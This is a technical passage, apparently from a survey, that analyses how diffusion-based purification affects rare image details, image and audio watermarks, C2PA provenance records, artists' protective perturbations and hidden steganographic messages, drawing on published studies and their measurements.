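With σ² = 0.01, a change along a direction with λ = 1 keeps 99% of its size. At λ = 0.01 it keeps half, and at λ = 0.0001 about 1%. This noise is mild compared with DiffPure's ImageNet setting, which corresponds to σ² of about 0.27. At that level, a change along the λ = 0.01 direction keeps less than 4% of its size.

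Those figures describe the average output. A posterior sample also contains new random variation, with variance λσ²/(λ + σ²), which brings the total variance back up to λ. At λ = 0.0001, the purified picture has the normal amount of fine texture in that direction, but the correlation between this texture and the original is only 1%. Someone checking the output for missing texture would find none missing. If the original texture was the sensor's fingerprint, the picture would now have a new pattern that matches no camera.

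*The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) gives an exact solution, for a Gaussian prior, to the reverse process without added noise. The process smoothly stretches or shrinks each direction until its spread matches the prior's, which multiplies a change by √(λ/(λ + σ²)). At λ = 0.0001, 10% of a faint signal remains, whether attack or watermark, compared with 1% when noise is added. This may be part of the reason that Nie and colleagues measured much lower robustness when they removed the noise from the reverse process.

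Natural images are not Gaussian, but the same work found that the Gaussian solution accounts for much of how trained diffusion models behave during sampling. A mixture of several Gaussian clusters is a closer approximation. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the best denoiser for a mixture does the Gaussian calculation once for each cluster, then weights each result by the probability that the noisy picture belongs to that cluster. This weighting matters when the signal is an object that is either present or absent.

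### Worked example: a rare detail

Suppose that one picture in 1,000 contains a particular small detail, such as a fleck in a casting, whose ℓ2 size is three times σ. If an ideal posterior sampler purifies a million of these pictures and keeps one copy of each, how many of the 1,000 flecks survive?

Let y be the noised picture's reading along the fleck's pattern, in units of σ. It is centred on 0 without the fleck and on 3 with it. A reading of y favours the fleck by a factor of e^(3y − 4.5), so by Bayes' rule the probability that the fleck is there is

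p(y) = πe^(3y − 4.5) / (1 − π + πe^(3y − 4.5)), where π = 0.001

A typical true case has y = 3, which favours a fleck by about 90 to 1. But the prior odds are 999 to 1 against, so p(3), the probability that the sampler draws a fleck, is only 8%. When noise pushes the reading higher, the probability rises sharply. Averaging p(y) over all the readings that a true case can produce gives 24%, so the sampler keeps about 240 of the 1,000 flecks and removes about 760.

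About 760 flecks also appear in pictures that never had one. Given y, the original and the purified picture each have a fleck with the same probability p, independently of each other. The probability that a fleck was present and is removed is therefore p(1 − p), which is also the probability that one was absent and is added, so the purified collection still contains about 1,000 flecks. An auditor who compares defect rates before and after purification would see no change, although purification added about three-quarters of the flecks in the purified pictures.

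Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) proved this symmetry for any pair of groups in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They studied programs that sharpen blurry pictures. One of these, PULSE, had turned a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. In one experiment, they trained a model on pictures of 20% cats and 80% dogs, then shrank 125 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs to 8 by 8 pixels and reconstructed them. Posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. The counts are similar, but the error rates are 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. PULSE got 101 cats and only 10 dogs wrong.

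A purifier that always chose the likelier answer would behave more like PULSE. In the fleck example, it would keep about 210 true flecks and add about 70 false ones, so the apparent number of defects would drop from 1,000 to 280. It would make far fewer total errors than the sampler, and the drop might at least alert the auditor.

Rarity alone makes a large difference. Each row below has the same detail and the same noise.

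| How common the detail is | Share of true cases that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the fleck has one known shape and position, that nothing else in the picture indicates whether it is present, and that the prior matches its true frequency exactly. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the model had learned a frequency of 1 in 10,000 when the true frequency was 1 in 1,000, it would keep about 90 real flecks and add about 90 false ones, so the total would be wrong as well. A model trained on pictures without flecks might assign them almost no probability and remove nearly all of them.

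Survival also depends on how strong the detail is, and the example is pessimistic on this point. An equally rare detail six times as strong as the noise would survive about 96% of the time. The thin crack from the earlier size comparison is about 14 times σ at DiffPure's ImageNet setting, so an ideal sampler with the right prior would almost never lose it, even if it could lie in any of a million places. When a real purifier removes such a crack, the likely cause is its learned prior or its approximations, and better training could help. Measured losses of defects and lesions are therefore evidence about particular models as well as about purification in principle.

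Keeping more than one purified copy can recover some of the loss. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) considers a classifier whose tumour probabilities are well calibrated on clean scans. Averaging those probabilities over many independent posterior samples gives the correct probability of a tumour given the degraded scan, whereas applying the classifier to a single averaged reconstruction generally does not. For the fleck, averaging would recover p(y), which is all the information that remains after the noise. A typical true case would still get only 8%, but an inspector could choose to check every case above 1%.

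### What gets through

Large signals survive purification, and so do signals in directions where natural pictures vary widely. The Tree-Ring watermark is large and lies in such directions, since it changes the composition of the picture, and diffusion purification hardly weakens it. To remove it, a purifier would have to assign a low probability to an ordinary arrangement of objects. But attackers can use the same directions. DiffBreak's smooth perturbations got through DiffPure almost every time, so surviving purification is not evidence that a signal is legitimate.

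A small watermark could also survive by exploiting the encoder. Neural encoders have adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to the input that move the code a long way. Zhao and colleagues note that a watermark aligned with one of these could have an L far above 1, which would protect it against regeneration through that encoder. This would not protect it against a purifier that adds noise directly to the pixels.

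The purifier can do better if its operator specifies what to protect, for example by changing the prior. Jalal and colleagues prove that for any division of pictures into groups, some reweighting of the groups gives each the same chance of surviving reconstruction. For two groups, the weights are equal. In the fleck example, this means running the sampler as though half of all pictures had flecks, which raises the flecks' survival rate from 24% to 90%. But it also adds flecks to about 10% of the clean pictures, nearly 100,000 in total. This might be acceptable for a first screening, but not for a record of which castings have defects.

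A fixed watermark is easier to preserve. If the operator knows its secret pattern, which is one direction among 196,608 in the space of images, the purifier can avoid adding noise along that direction and copy the value there straight from the input to the output. The watermark survives in full, and this lets through only the part of an attacker's perturbation that lies along the same direction. A pattern that depends on the picture would be harder to protect.

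Both methods require someone to specify the signal before the filter runs. A news agency can do this for its own watermark, but nobody can do it for the sensor pattern of a phone that investigators have not yet seized, or for a kind of defect that no inspector has seen before.

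## Invisible watermarks: what survives and what does not

A watermarking system has an embedder, which hides a message in an image, and a detector, which later tries to read it. The message is usually a string of 0s and 1s that identifies an owner or an image generator. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that many embedders first add redundant bits to the message, so that the detector can correct some errors, and then use a secret key to turn the result into a faint pattern. Someone without the key shouldn't be able to read or forge the watermark.

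### How many bits must match

The detector produces a string from any image, with or without a watermark, and about half the bits will match the expected message by chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat each bit read from an unmarked image as the toss of a fair coin. For a message of k bits, the probability that an unmarked image matches it in at least m places is

(1/2ᵏ) · Σ C(k, i), summed over i = m, …, k

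where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of k. A 32-bit string has about 4.29 billion possible values, and about 43 million of them match a given message in 23 or more places. That is 1.0% of the total, so a detector that requires 23 matching bits raises a false alarm on about one unmarked image in a hundred. If it required only 22, the rate would be 2.5%.

Researchers often accept a 1% false-alarm rate, but a platform that checks a million unmarked pictures would then wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. For provenance, *Editing Away the Evidence* suggests a rate such as one in a million. At that rate, at least 30 bits of a 32-bit watermark would have to match, so a damaged watermark that still passes the 1% test could easily fail the stricter one.

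Longer watermarks can be detected after more damage. If processing leaves each bit with a 60% chance of being right, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would find a 32-bit watermark about 12% of the time and a 100-bit one (which needs 63 matching bits) about 30% of the time. Reading the full message is much harder than detecting the watermark. If each of 100 bits has a 95% chance of being right, the detector will almost never miss the watermark, but without error correction the full message will be recovered only 0.6% of the time. A watermark can therefore have a "recovery rate" near zero and still be easy to detect.

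The coin-toss model is also only an approximation, and many newer detectors compute a continuous score instead of counting bits. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) set thresholds for seven watermarks using 100 unmarked images each, aiming for 1% false alarms. On 500 other images, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0.8% to 3.4%.

### Watermarks added afterwards and watermarks built in

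The news agency with the ambulance photograph has to add its watermark to a finished picture. DwtDctSvd, an older method for doing this, splits the picture's brightness into frequency bands and small blocks, then slightly adjusts the numbers that describe each block. Newer methods train a neural embedder and detector together, applying distortions such as JPEG compression and blur between the two so that the embedder learns to place the watermark where it will survive them. StegaStamp is also trained to withstand printing and rephotographing.

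An image generator can instead add the watermark as it makes the picture. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the frequencies of the noise that a diffusion model starts from. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise, then looks for the pattern. Another method, PRC, uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code. Without the key, no efficient program should be able to tell its marked pictures from unmarked ones.

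Such a watermark can change a picture a lot without being visible, because nobody expects a particular picture from a given prompt. A photograph, however, must still look like the original after it is watermarked. Most of these methods work only for pictures that a model generates, but ZoDiac estimates a starting noise for an existing image and adjusts that noise to carry a watermark.

### Deliberate regeneration: the early result

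Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks that an owner adds to a finished picture: DwtDctSvd and three neural methods, RivaGAN, SSL and StegaStamp. They used 500 photographs and 500 images generated by Stable Diffusion. Before any processing, the detectors found the watermark in every photograph. The researchers then regenerated the images with a diffusion model and with two autoencoders. All three removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL watermarks, with little visible damage apart from some blurring by the autoencoders. StegaStamp was more resistant, and only the diffusion model with substantial noise removed it effectively.

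StegaStamp resists removal, but it degrades images more than the other three watermarks. Its marked photographs scored 28.5 decibels on PSNR, a measure of closeness to the original, while the others scored between 39.4 and 41.8. Every 20 decibels corresponds to a factor of ten in the typical pixel error, so StegaStamp changes pixels about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much as the others. It also leaves visible blur. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of its resistance to the size of the change, which fits their theoretical limit on detection.

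They also note that their method resembles purification but has the opposite purpose, and that DiffPure is similar to one version of it. Like most operators who install a purifier, their attacker does not know which watermark an image carries and cannot query the detector. These removal rates are therefore a reasonable warning that a purifier might remove watermarks by accident, although the exact figures depend on the model and the amount of noise.

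The autoencoders raise a similar concern about storage, because both came from a library of learned image compressors. A website that adopted such a compressor to save space could remove watermarks from its whole collection, even without adding noise or trying to defend against attacks.

### Ordinary editing

Most people who regenerate a picture want to change how it looks. *Editing Away the Evidence* distinguishes a user who only wants a brighter photograph or fewer blemishes from one who suspects that editing weakens watermarks and chooses an editor partly for that reason. A third kind of user optimises the output to evade the detector. A missing watermark is poor evidence of intent because the first two kinds of user may send the same request to the same editor.

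*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best measurements of accidental loss. The researchers mainly used FLUX.1 Kontext, a large model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They tested three watermarks. VINE and TrustMark add 100 bits to existing pictures, and SleeperMark builds 48 bits into pictures from its own generator. The instructions for pictures of bedrooms and churches changed the type of scene, such as turning a church into a gothic cathedral. The instructions for everyday pictures changed the style or lighting, or added something small such as a butterfly. The table gives the share of watermarks that the detectors still found after editing, at a 1% false-alarm threshold.

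| Watermark | Bedrooms | Churches | Everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 24% | 42% | 65% |
| TrustMark | 16% | 42% | 61% |
| SleeperMark | 18% | 34% | 75% |

Each figure comes from only 30 test pictures, edited several times, so small differences between figures mean little. But even under the milder instructions, the editor destroyed at least a quarter of the watermarks. VINE's result is the most surprising because VINE was designed to survive AI editing.

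Watermark survival depended heavily on the editor. DiffusionCLIP, an older editor that works directly on pixels, left between 95% and 100% of the same watermarks detectable. Eff-Diff, a similar editor, left at least 83% detectable, except for SleeperMark on bedroom images, where only 44% were. A developer can train a watermark against known editors but can't control which one people will use next year.

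Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost watermarks by retraining the VINE and TrustMark detectors on edited pictures. For bedrooms, they used up to 3,200 edits, but the retrained detectors still found only 15% to 23% of the watermarks. They conclude that the editor had erased the information. A theorem supports the general point: if an edited picture retains I bits of information about a random message of B bits, any detector gets the whole message wrong with probability at least

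1 − (I + 1)/B

For example, if 10 bits of information about a 100-bit message remain, every detector will misread the message at least 89% of the time. But the theorem does not show how much information FLUX.1 Kontext left behind. The 3,200 edits came from only 50 pictures, and the detectors memorised those pictures instead of learning a method that worked on new ones. Detectors trained on more varied pictures might have recovered more, so the experiment is suggestive but not conclusive.

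A second experiment shows that the loss is avoidable. Wu and colleagues retrained the editor itself, penalising it whenever the watermark became unreadable. Detection rose to between 98% and 100% for all three watermarks, and the edited pictures stayed close to what the original editor produced. At most about 1% of unmarked pictures came out with a detectable watermark, so the new editor was not simply adding one to every picture. When a VINE or TrustMark picture carried a message that the editor had never seen, it preserved between 92% and 99% of the bits.

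This result helps explain why the original editor fails to reproduce the watermark. FLUX.1 Kontext starts from noise but also receives an encoded copy of the input at every step. The retrained version changes only the last six of 28 steps and gets its information about the watermark from that same copy. The encoding must therefore preserve most of the watermark, so the original editor receives this information but does not reproduce it. A purifier that receives only a heavily noised image may lack this information.

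#### A group of overlapping preprints

Other papers reach similar conclusions about accidental loss, but they are not independent confirmation. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (Fu, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion often reduced decoding rates to between 0% and 5%. *Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-zero recovery for StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE. Each shares two authors with *Editing Away the Evidence*, and all three papers make nearly the same argument, that nothing in the prior leads the model to restore a watermark.

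*Editing Away the Evidence* describes the values in all its tables as hypothetical, chosen to match trends in earlier work. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026), another preprint on the same theme, also presents hypothetical tables. The recovery rates in both are not measurements, although readers could easily mistake them for measurements. *Editing Away the Evidence* also warns that a local edit can alter the rest of the picture. This claim is better supported, because Nebioglu and colleagues measured the effect.

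#### Watermarks in the starting noise

Lee and Cho tested eight watermarks embedded in a generator's starting noise against five editing methods, using 100 source captions. The edits included swapping an object, replacing a background and changing the style. At the main settings, detectors found Tree-Ring in 63% to 80% of edited pictures, depending on the editor, and the other seven watermarks in 98.6% to 100%.

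Tree-Ring's losses under editing are compatible with its strong performance in regeneration tests. Regeneration is meant to keep the content that carries Tree-Ring, while editing deliberately changes some of it. Zhao and colleagues detected the watermark in at least 99.4% of pictures after regeneration by either of two autoencoders or by a diffusion model, though they tested the diffusion model at only one moderate noise level.

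To explain the differences between methods, Lee and Cho measured how well each detector separated marked from unmarked pictures before editing. Their measure is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

where μ₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the detector's scores for marked pictures, and μ₀ and s₀ are the same for unmarked ones. A large d′ means that the scores can fall a long way before the two groups overlap. Methods with a larger d′ before editing generally survived better, particularly when Lee and Cho also compressed, blurred or otherwise distorted the edited picture. After those distortions, average detection was 36% to 47% for Tree-Ring and 80% to 93% for PRC, and at least 99% for the four strongest methods.

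This could be a coincidence, since the methods differ in many other ways. Lee and Cho therefore varied the strength of two watermarks while keeping the rest of each method the same. In all six combinations of watermark and editor, a stronger watermark left better separation after editing but somewhat reduced the picture's fidelity. They also tested whether watermarks survive because editors avoid the areas that the detector relies on, but accounting for this added almost nothing to their predictions. The d′ measure does not fully explain survival, and predictions based on it transferred unevenly to methods that Lee and Cho had left out.

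A watermark can weaken before its detection rate falls. After one edit, six of the methods kept 56% to 70% of their original separation, though most of them still had perfect or nearly perfect detection. Five edits in a row reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate from 98% to 6%. Five other methods were still at 100%, but four of those had lost separation. Someone who checks a watermark after one pass through a purifier could conclude that it is safe when it has already lost a third of its separation.

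### Why removal rates range from 1% to over 99%

*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* tested the method of Zhao and colleagues on pictures with a PRC watermark, and the method removed the watermark from only 2 of 186. A newer regenerator, CtrlRegen+, removed it from 334 of 500. Three other approaches in the same study removed it from every marked picture tested. The table orders the methods by how much they changed the picture, measured by LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference in which 0 means no difference.

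| Method | Median change (LPIPS) | PRC watermarks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration by Zhao and colleagues | 0.066 | 1% of 186 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 0.120 | 67% of 500 |
| UnMarker, which optimises pixels directly | 0.217 | 100% of 186 |
| Repeated inpainting of small patches | 0.357 | 100% of 123 |
| Altering the estimated starting noise | 0.426 | 100% of 168 |

Removal increases with the amount of change, so the first method's gentleness is part of the explanation. CtrlRegen+ rebuilds the picture from progressively noisier versions, with extra guidance to preserve the layout and colours, so it can replace more of the original without making the picture look wrong. The last two methods often changed the picture too much to be practical. Only 47 of 100 sample outputs from repeated inpainting, and 6 of 100 from altering the starting noise, stayed within the study's limit for acceptable change.

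The type of watermark is the other part of the explanation. DwtDctSvd makes small changes to an image's pixels, while PRC alters the noise from which the whole image is generated. A PRC image has no nearly identical unmarked original to return to, so the theoretical limit on detection gives little guarantee that the watermark will be removed.

The amount of visible change only partly explains whether a watermark survives. Lee and Cho's edits had average LPIPS scores between 0.19 and 0.28, well above the 0.12 for CtrlRegen+, but PRC survived at least 99.4% of them. The two studies may have measured LPIPS differently, but an editor that swaps one animal for another probably keeps more of the structure inherited from the starting noise than a regenerator that rebuilds every texture.

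Embedding a watermark during generation also does not guarantee that it will survive. SleeperMark is embedded this way, and it did no better than TrustMark and VINE in most of the tests with FLUX.1 Kontext. Lee and Cho did not test that editor, and Wu and colleagues did not test the watermarks that survived best in Lee and Cho's study, so it is too early to say that any of these methods will survive whichever editors people use.

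### Watermarks in commercial use

Governments increasingly expect generators to label their output. Cao and colleagues report that China requires watermarks on AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act includes machine-readable watermarks among its transparency measures. How well watermarks work in practice therefore matters more than their best laboratory results.

Some of the watermarks that failed in the early tests were in real products. Zhao and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion uses DwtDctSvd as its default watermark and also uses RivaGAN. TrustMark, which lost 39% to 84% of its detections in the FLUX.1 Kontext tests, comes from Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, according to Guo and colleagues.

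Google's SynthID is a more prominent example, but published descriptions of it conflict. Cao and colleagues say Google embeds the watermark during generation, while Google's own account, *SynthID-Image* (2025), describes an encoder that adds it to the finished image. Google chose this approach because it works with any generator and is easier to deploy. *SynthID-Image* reports that one variant of the system has better detection, image quality and resistance to a wide range of transformations than earlier methods. Because SynthID-Image adds its watermark after generation, the strong results for watermarks in the starting noise do not carry over to it.

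The best outside evidence on removing SynthID, Google's watermark, is limited. *MarkNull* (2026) reports a test on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator and describes it as the first study of how a commercial image watermark withstands removal. The watermark survived one existing method but failed under more advanced ones. The study attributes these failures to Google adding the watermark after generation. Google has not released the detector, so the test relied on the Gemini assistant's verification feature. Because the sample was small and access to the detector was indirect, the test shows that removal is possible but gives no reliable rate. It also covered only deliberate removal, so it does not measure how often ordinary edits erase SynthID by accident.

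### Audio watermarks

Audio generators raise the same questions about origin. Researchers have also adapted DiffPure to protect speech systems from adversarial sounds. In *Black-box Audio Watermark Removal via Diffusion Priors*, Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how diffusion affects five audio watermarks. They regenerated the spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and used another neural network to turn it back into sound. The test covered 100 clips each of speech, music and environmental sounds.

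The table shows the share of watermarks that the detectors still found at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found 97% to 100% when no processing was applied. MP3 is ordinary audio compression, and EnCodec is a learned compressor for sound.

| Watermark | MP3, speech | EnCodec, speech | Diffusion, speech | Diffusion, music | Diffusion, environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
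| WavMark | 97% | Under 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TimbreWM | 100% | Under 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Perth | 100% | 50% | 0% | 46% | 19% |
| SilentCipher | 34% | Under 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Diffusion removed all five watermarks from speech. When sixteen people rated the sound quality out of 100, their average ratings fell by only one to three points for speech, and by three to eleven for music and environmental sounds.

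Perth, a commercial watermark from Resemble AI, partly survived on music and environmental sounds. Stronger noise removed more of it, but some remained even at the highest level tested. Yao and colleagues found that Perth changes the sound about four to ten times as much as the other watermarks, which also affects sound quality. This is the same trade-off as with StegaStamp.

The EnCodec results are more relevant to accidental loss, because someone could use a learned compressor just to make a voice recording smaller. In this test, EnCodec removed three of the watermarks and made Perth undetectable in half the clips, although listeners rated the result at 97 out of 100. MP3 compression, which watermark developers have long expected, left four of the five watermarks almost untouched.

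A watermark's resistance to one process also predicted little about its resistance to another. AudioSeal survived EnCodec completely, but its detector failed when Yao and colleagues converted the sound to a spectrogram and back, without any diffusion. Perth survived that conversion in every speech clip, but EnCodec made it undetectable in half of them.

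## Signed provenance records, protective noise and hidden messages

A provenance record is signed data attached to an image file, unlike a watermark, which is part of the picture itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for these records. *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3, from January 2026, and version 2.4 followed later that year. The news agency could attach such a record to its ambulance photograph, listing which camera took it, when, and how an editor later changed it.

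### What the signature covers

The agency's software writes a set of *assertions*, separate statements about the picture, such as its date or editing history. It then computes a *hash* of each one, a short number calculated from the data that in practice changes whenever the data does. The software lists the assertions and their hashes in a document called the *claim* and signs it with the agency's secret key. If someone later rewrites an assertion, its hash no longer matches the signed list. The signed package, or *manifest*, usually goes inside the image file.

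At least one assertion must tie the record to the file. This *hard binding* is normally a hash of the file's bytes, excluding the part that holds the manifest. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed value. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, the chance that a different file matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The signature identifies the signer and reveals changes to the record, but it does not guarantee that the record is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that C2PA did not design the standard to determine authenticity, and that the hash does not protect the bytes it leaves out. The signer also does not vouch for everything in the file. In C2PA's example, the hash may cover a GPS location in the ordinary metadata, but the signer is responsible for the location's accuracy only if they repeat it in a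 signed assertion.

### How regeneration breaks the link

The hash depends on the file's bytes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that saving the picture in another format invalidates the hash, even if the picture looks the same. A purifier changes nearly every pixel value, so no useful noise level is low enough to preserve the binding.

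The surrounding software determines what a later reader learns. DiffPure takes in and returns pixel values, so the manifest never reaches it. If the operator saves only the output, the new file has no record and looks like a file that never had one. If the software copies the old manifest across, the check fails and the reader learns that the file has changed. A failed check is less convenient for the operator but much more useful to an investigator, although it doesn't show whether a purifier, a forger or routine recompression changed the file.

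### Looking up a lost record

The C2PA standard includes a way to recover missing manifests. The agency can keep a copy of each manifest in an online repository, along with a *soft binding*, an identifier that depends on the picture's content instead of its exact bytes. The soft binding can be either an invisible watermark carrying a key that points to the manifest, or a *fingerprint*, a compact description of the picture that software calculates and uses to search a registry for a close match.

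*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies of images. At least one of the two linked the copy to its provenance record in 69% of cases, leaving almost a third of the copies with no link. The watermark tests covered ordinary processing such as compression and cropping. Purified images could easily do worse, because regeneration removes many watermarks.

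Fingerprints should survive purification better, because they mostly describe the coarse structure that a purifier keeps. One open standard, ISCC, shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels before calculating its code. Even so, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark changed the ISCC code of 62% of images too much to match, and a purifier typically changes a picture more than a watermark does. Fingerprints from neural networks were more robust in their tests. The best one with a permissive licence recognised 65% of transformed images at a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons.

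| Route back to the record | After ordinary recompression | After regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest inside the file | Lost unless software copies it | Lost unless software copies it |
| Hash of the file | Broken | Broken |
| Watermark lookup | Usually works | Often fails |
| Fingerprint lookup | Usually works | Probably works, depending on the fingerprint |

The false-match rate has to be so low because each search compares a picture with the whole registry. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N registered pictures is

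1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ᴺ

This is about 1% for 100,000 pictures, 10% for a million and 63% for ten million. Watermarks can produce false matches too. Across all versions of TrustMark, the standard detector reported a watermark in 6% to 15% of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific key the verifier expects.

A correct match can also mislead. If a hospital registers a scan and a purifier later shifts the edge of a lesion, the purified scan would probably still match the fingerprint. A doctor could then retrieve a valid signed record for a picture whose measurements have changed. This is a good reason for C2PA's rule against using a soft binding as a hard one. The lookup identifies the original scan, but the doctor would have to compare the two scans to see what has changed.

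### How an honest operator can declare the loss

An operator who purifies a picture and keeps the result can give it a new record. The standard treats any existing file that goes into a new one as an *ingredient*. For the ambulance photograph, the process would be:

1. The operator's software checks the agency's manifest before purification.
2. It purifies the picture and saves the result.
3. It writes an assertion that names the agency's photograph as an ingredient, and another that describes the purification.
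4. It copies the agency's manifest into the new file alongside its own.
5. It hashes the new file and signs the new claim with the operator's key.

The purified picture now passes the hash check, because the new hash was computed from the new bytes. The operator vouches for the purification, and the agency's signature still applies only to its own photograph. The old manifest contains the hash of the original file, so anyone who has kept that file can prove the agency signed it.

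This makes the loss visible, but the watermark and the sensor pattern are still missing from the purified copy, so the declaration helps an investigator most if the original still exists. It also depends on cooperation. C2PA recommends but does not require that software carry over an ingredient's manifests (it uses "should" rather than "shall"), and anyone can strip the new record as easily as the old one. If an operator deletes the purified copy right after classification, there is no new file to sign.

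### Protective noise: when the purifier serves the copier

Some artists add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures before publishing them, hoping that people will see almost no difference. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes several tools for this. Glaze shifts a neural network's representation of a picture towards another artist's style, so that a generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Mist interferes with the denoising steps that the generator learns. Nightshade targets concepts, for example by altering pictures of dogs so that the generator learns something closer to cats.

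Technically, the copier's generator is now the model under attack, and purification defends it. An ordinary attacker facing a new purifier can design a new perturbation. Artists cannot recall pictures that people have already downloaded, so, as *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) points out, they cannot adapt the protective noise to later purifiers. The copier also needs to succeed only once. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that successful purification removes most of the protection, and the copier can then edit the picture without restriction.

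#### AntiPure

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested five protections on photographs of faces. They purified the protected photographs with GrIDPure, a variant of DiffPure that makes many light passes over overlapping parts of an image. They then trained Stable Diffusion on the purified photographs to produce new pictures of the same people, using DreamBooth, which needs only a few examples. A face-recognition program scored how closely the new faces matched the real ones, so a lower score means better protection.

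The score was 0.69 for unprotected photographs from the CelebA-HQ collection. With four older protections, it was between 0.64 and 0.67 after purification, so little of their effect remained. With AntiPure, the new method, it was 0.61. On a second collection, the score was 0.55 with AntiPure and between 0.59 and 0.61 with the older protections.

AntiPure attacks the purifier itself rather than trying to carry a perturbation through it intact. It pushes the purifier to produce faulty fine detail and disrupts its estimate of how much noise remains, so more purification made AntiPure stronger. Between 10 and 40 passes, AntiPure's score improved from 0.64 to 0.60 (lower is better), while that of Anti-DreamBooth, the best older method, worsened from 0.60 to 0.64.

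These are modest gains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide a person's identity, and say its main benefit is leaving flaws that help viewers recognise a fake. AntiPure also needs full access to the purifier's network, which an artist would rarely have. The comparison with 0.69 may overstate the effect of all five methods, because purification could lower the score a little by itself and the unprotected photographs in that test were not purified.

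#### BlurGuard

Kim and colleagues noticed that most protective noise contains more fine detail than natural pictures do, which makes the noise easy to remove. Their method, BlurGuard, blurs the noise by a different amount in each region until the picture's overall mix of coarse and fine detail looks natural again. Like DiffBreak's smooth attacks, the blurred noise is harder for a purifier to separate from ordinary variation between pictures.

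In their main test, Kim and colleagues edited 80 photographs with Stable Diffusion. They tried seven ways of removing the protective noise, from JPEG compression to DiffPure and GrIDPure, and for each picture counted only the one that weakened the protection most. The scores below are FID, which measures the statistical difference between two sets of pictures. Here the two sets are edits of the protected photographs and edits of the originals, so a higher score means the protection disrupted the editing more.

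| Protection | Before purification | After the most damaging purifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 39% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

After purification, BlurGuard leads the best older method by only about 10%, and FID is a rough measure with so few pictures. BlurGuard looks about twice as good as its rivals in the last column mostly because its score starts so much lower. Its lead was larger when the editor filled in the area around a face, at 163 to the best rival's 134.

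*I2V-DETACH* (2026), which protects photographs from being turned into videos, reports stronger protection than its rivals both after simple filters and after GrIDPure. None of these tests shows that a protection will survive a future purifier designed to defeat it, which is arguably the most important case for an artist deciding whether to publish.

Some pictures are also harder to protect than others. Martin and colleagues report that adding noise and then upscaling with AI removes protection best from artworks with flat colours and little texture to mask it. In some cases, people could not reliably tell the purified artwork from the unprotected original.

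### Hidden messages: when the defender wants the loss

*Steganography* means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file. Criminals can use it to smuggle malware into a company's network or stolen data out of it. A security team can look for hidden messages, but detectors trained on known hiding methods may miss messages hidden in new ways. The team can instead *sanitise* every picture, which means removing any hidden content it might contain without first checking for it.

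Robinette, Moyer and Johnson tested a publicly available diffusion model for this purpose in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023). They hid one small picture inside another, using two neural methods and a traditional one that changes the last binary digits of pixel values. They then added noise to the combined picture, had the diffusion model remove it, and tried to recover the hidden picture. The table gives the average correlation between the recovered picture and the true hidden picture over 1,000 pairs, where 1 is a perfect match.

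| Hiding method | Hidden picture before | After plain noise | After the diffusion model | Visible picture after the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last binary digits | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Neural, adapted to the visible picture | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Neural, usable with any picture | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Plain noise defeated the traditional method but not the neural ones, and it damaged the visible picture more. At the lowest noise level, the outline of a hidden boat was still recognisable, while at the highest the visible picture became blurred. Fewer than half of the 40 settings met both of the study's targets, which were a correlation of at least 0.95 for the visible picture and at most 0.30 for the hidden one.

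Robinette and colleagues also hid sentences from *Twelfth Night* in 250 sound clips. After a diffusion model trained on music processed the clips, between 44% and 49% of the hidden bits were wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

That makes the sentences unreadable, but a sender who expects the purifier can add redundancy. If a share p of the bits arrives wrong and the errors are independent, information theory allows each hidden bit to carry up to

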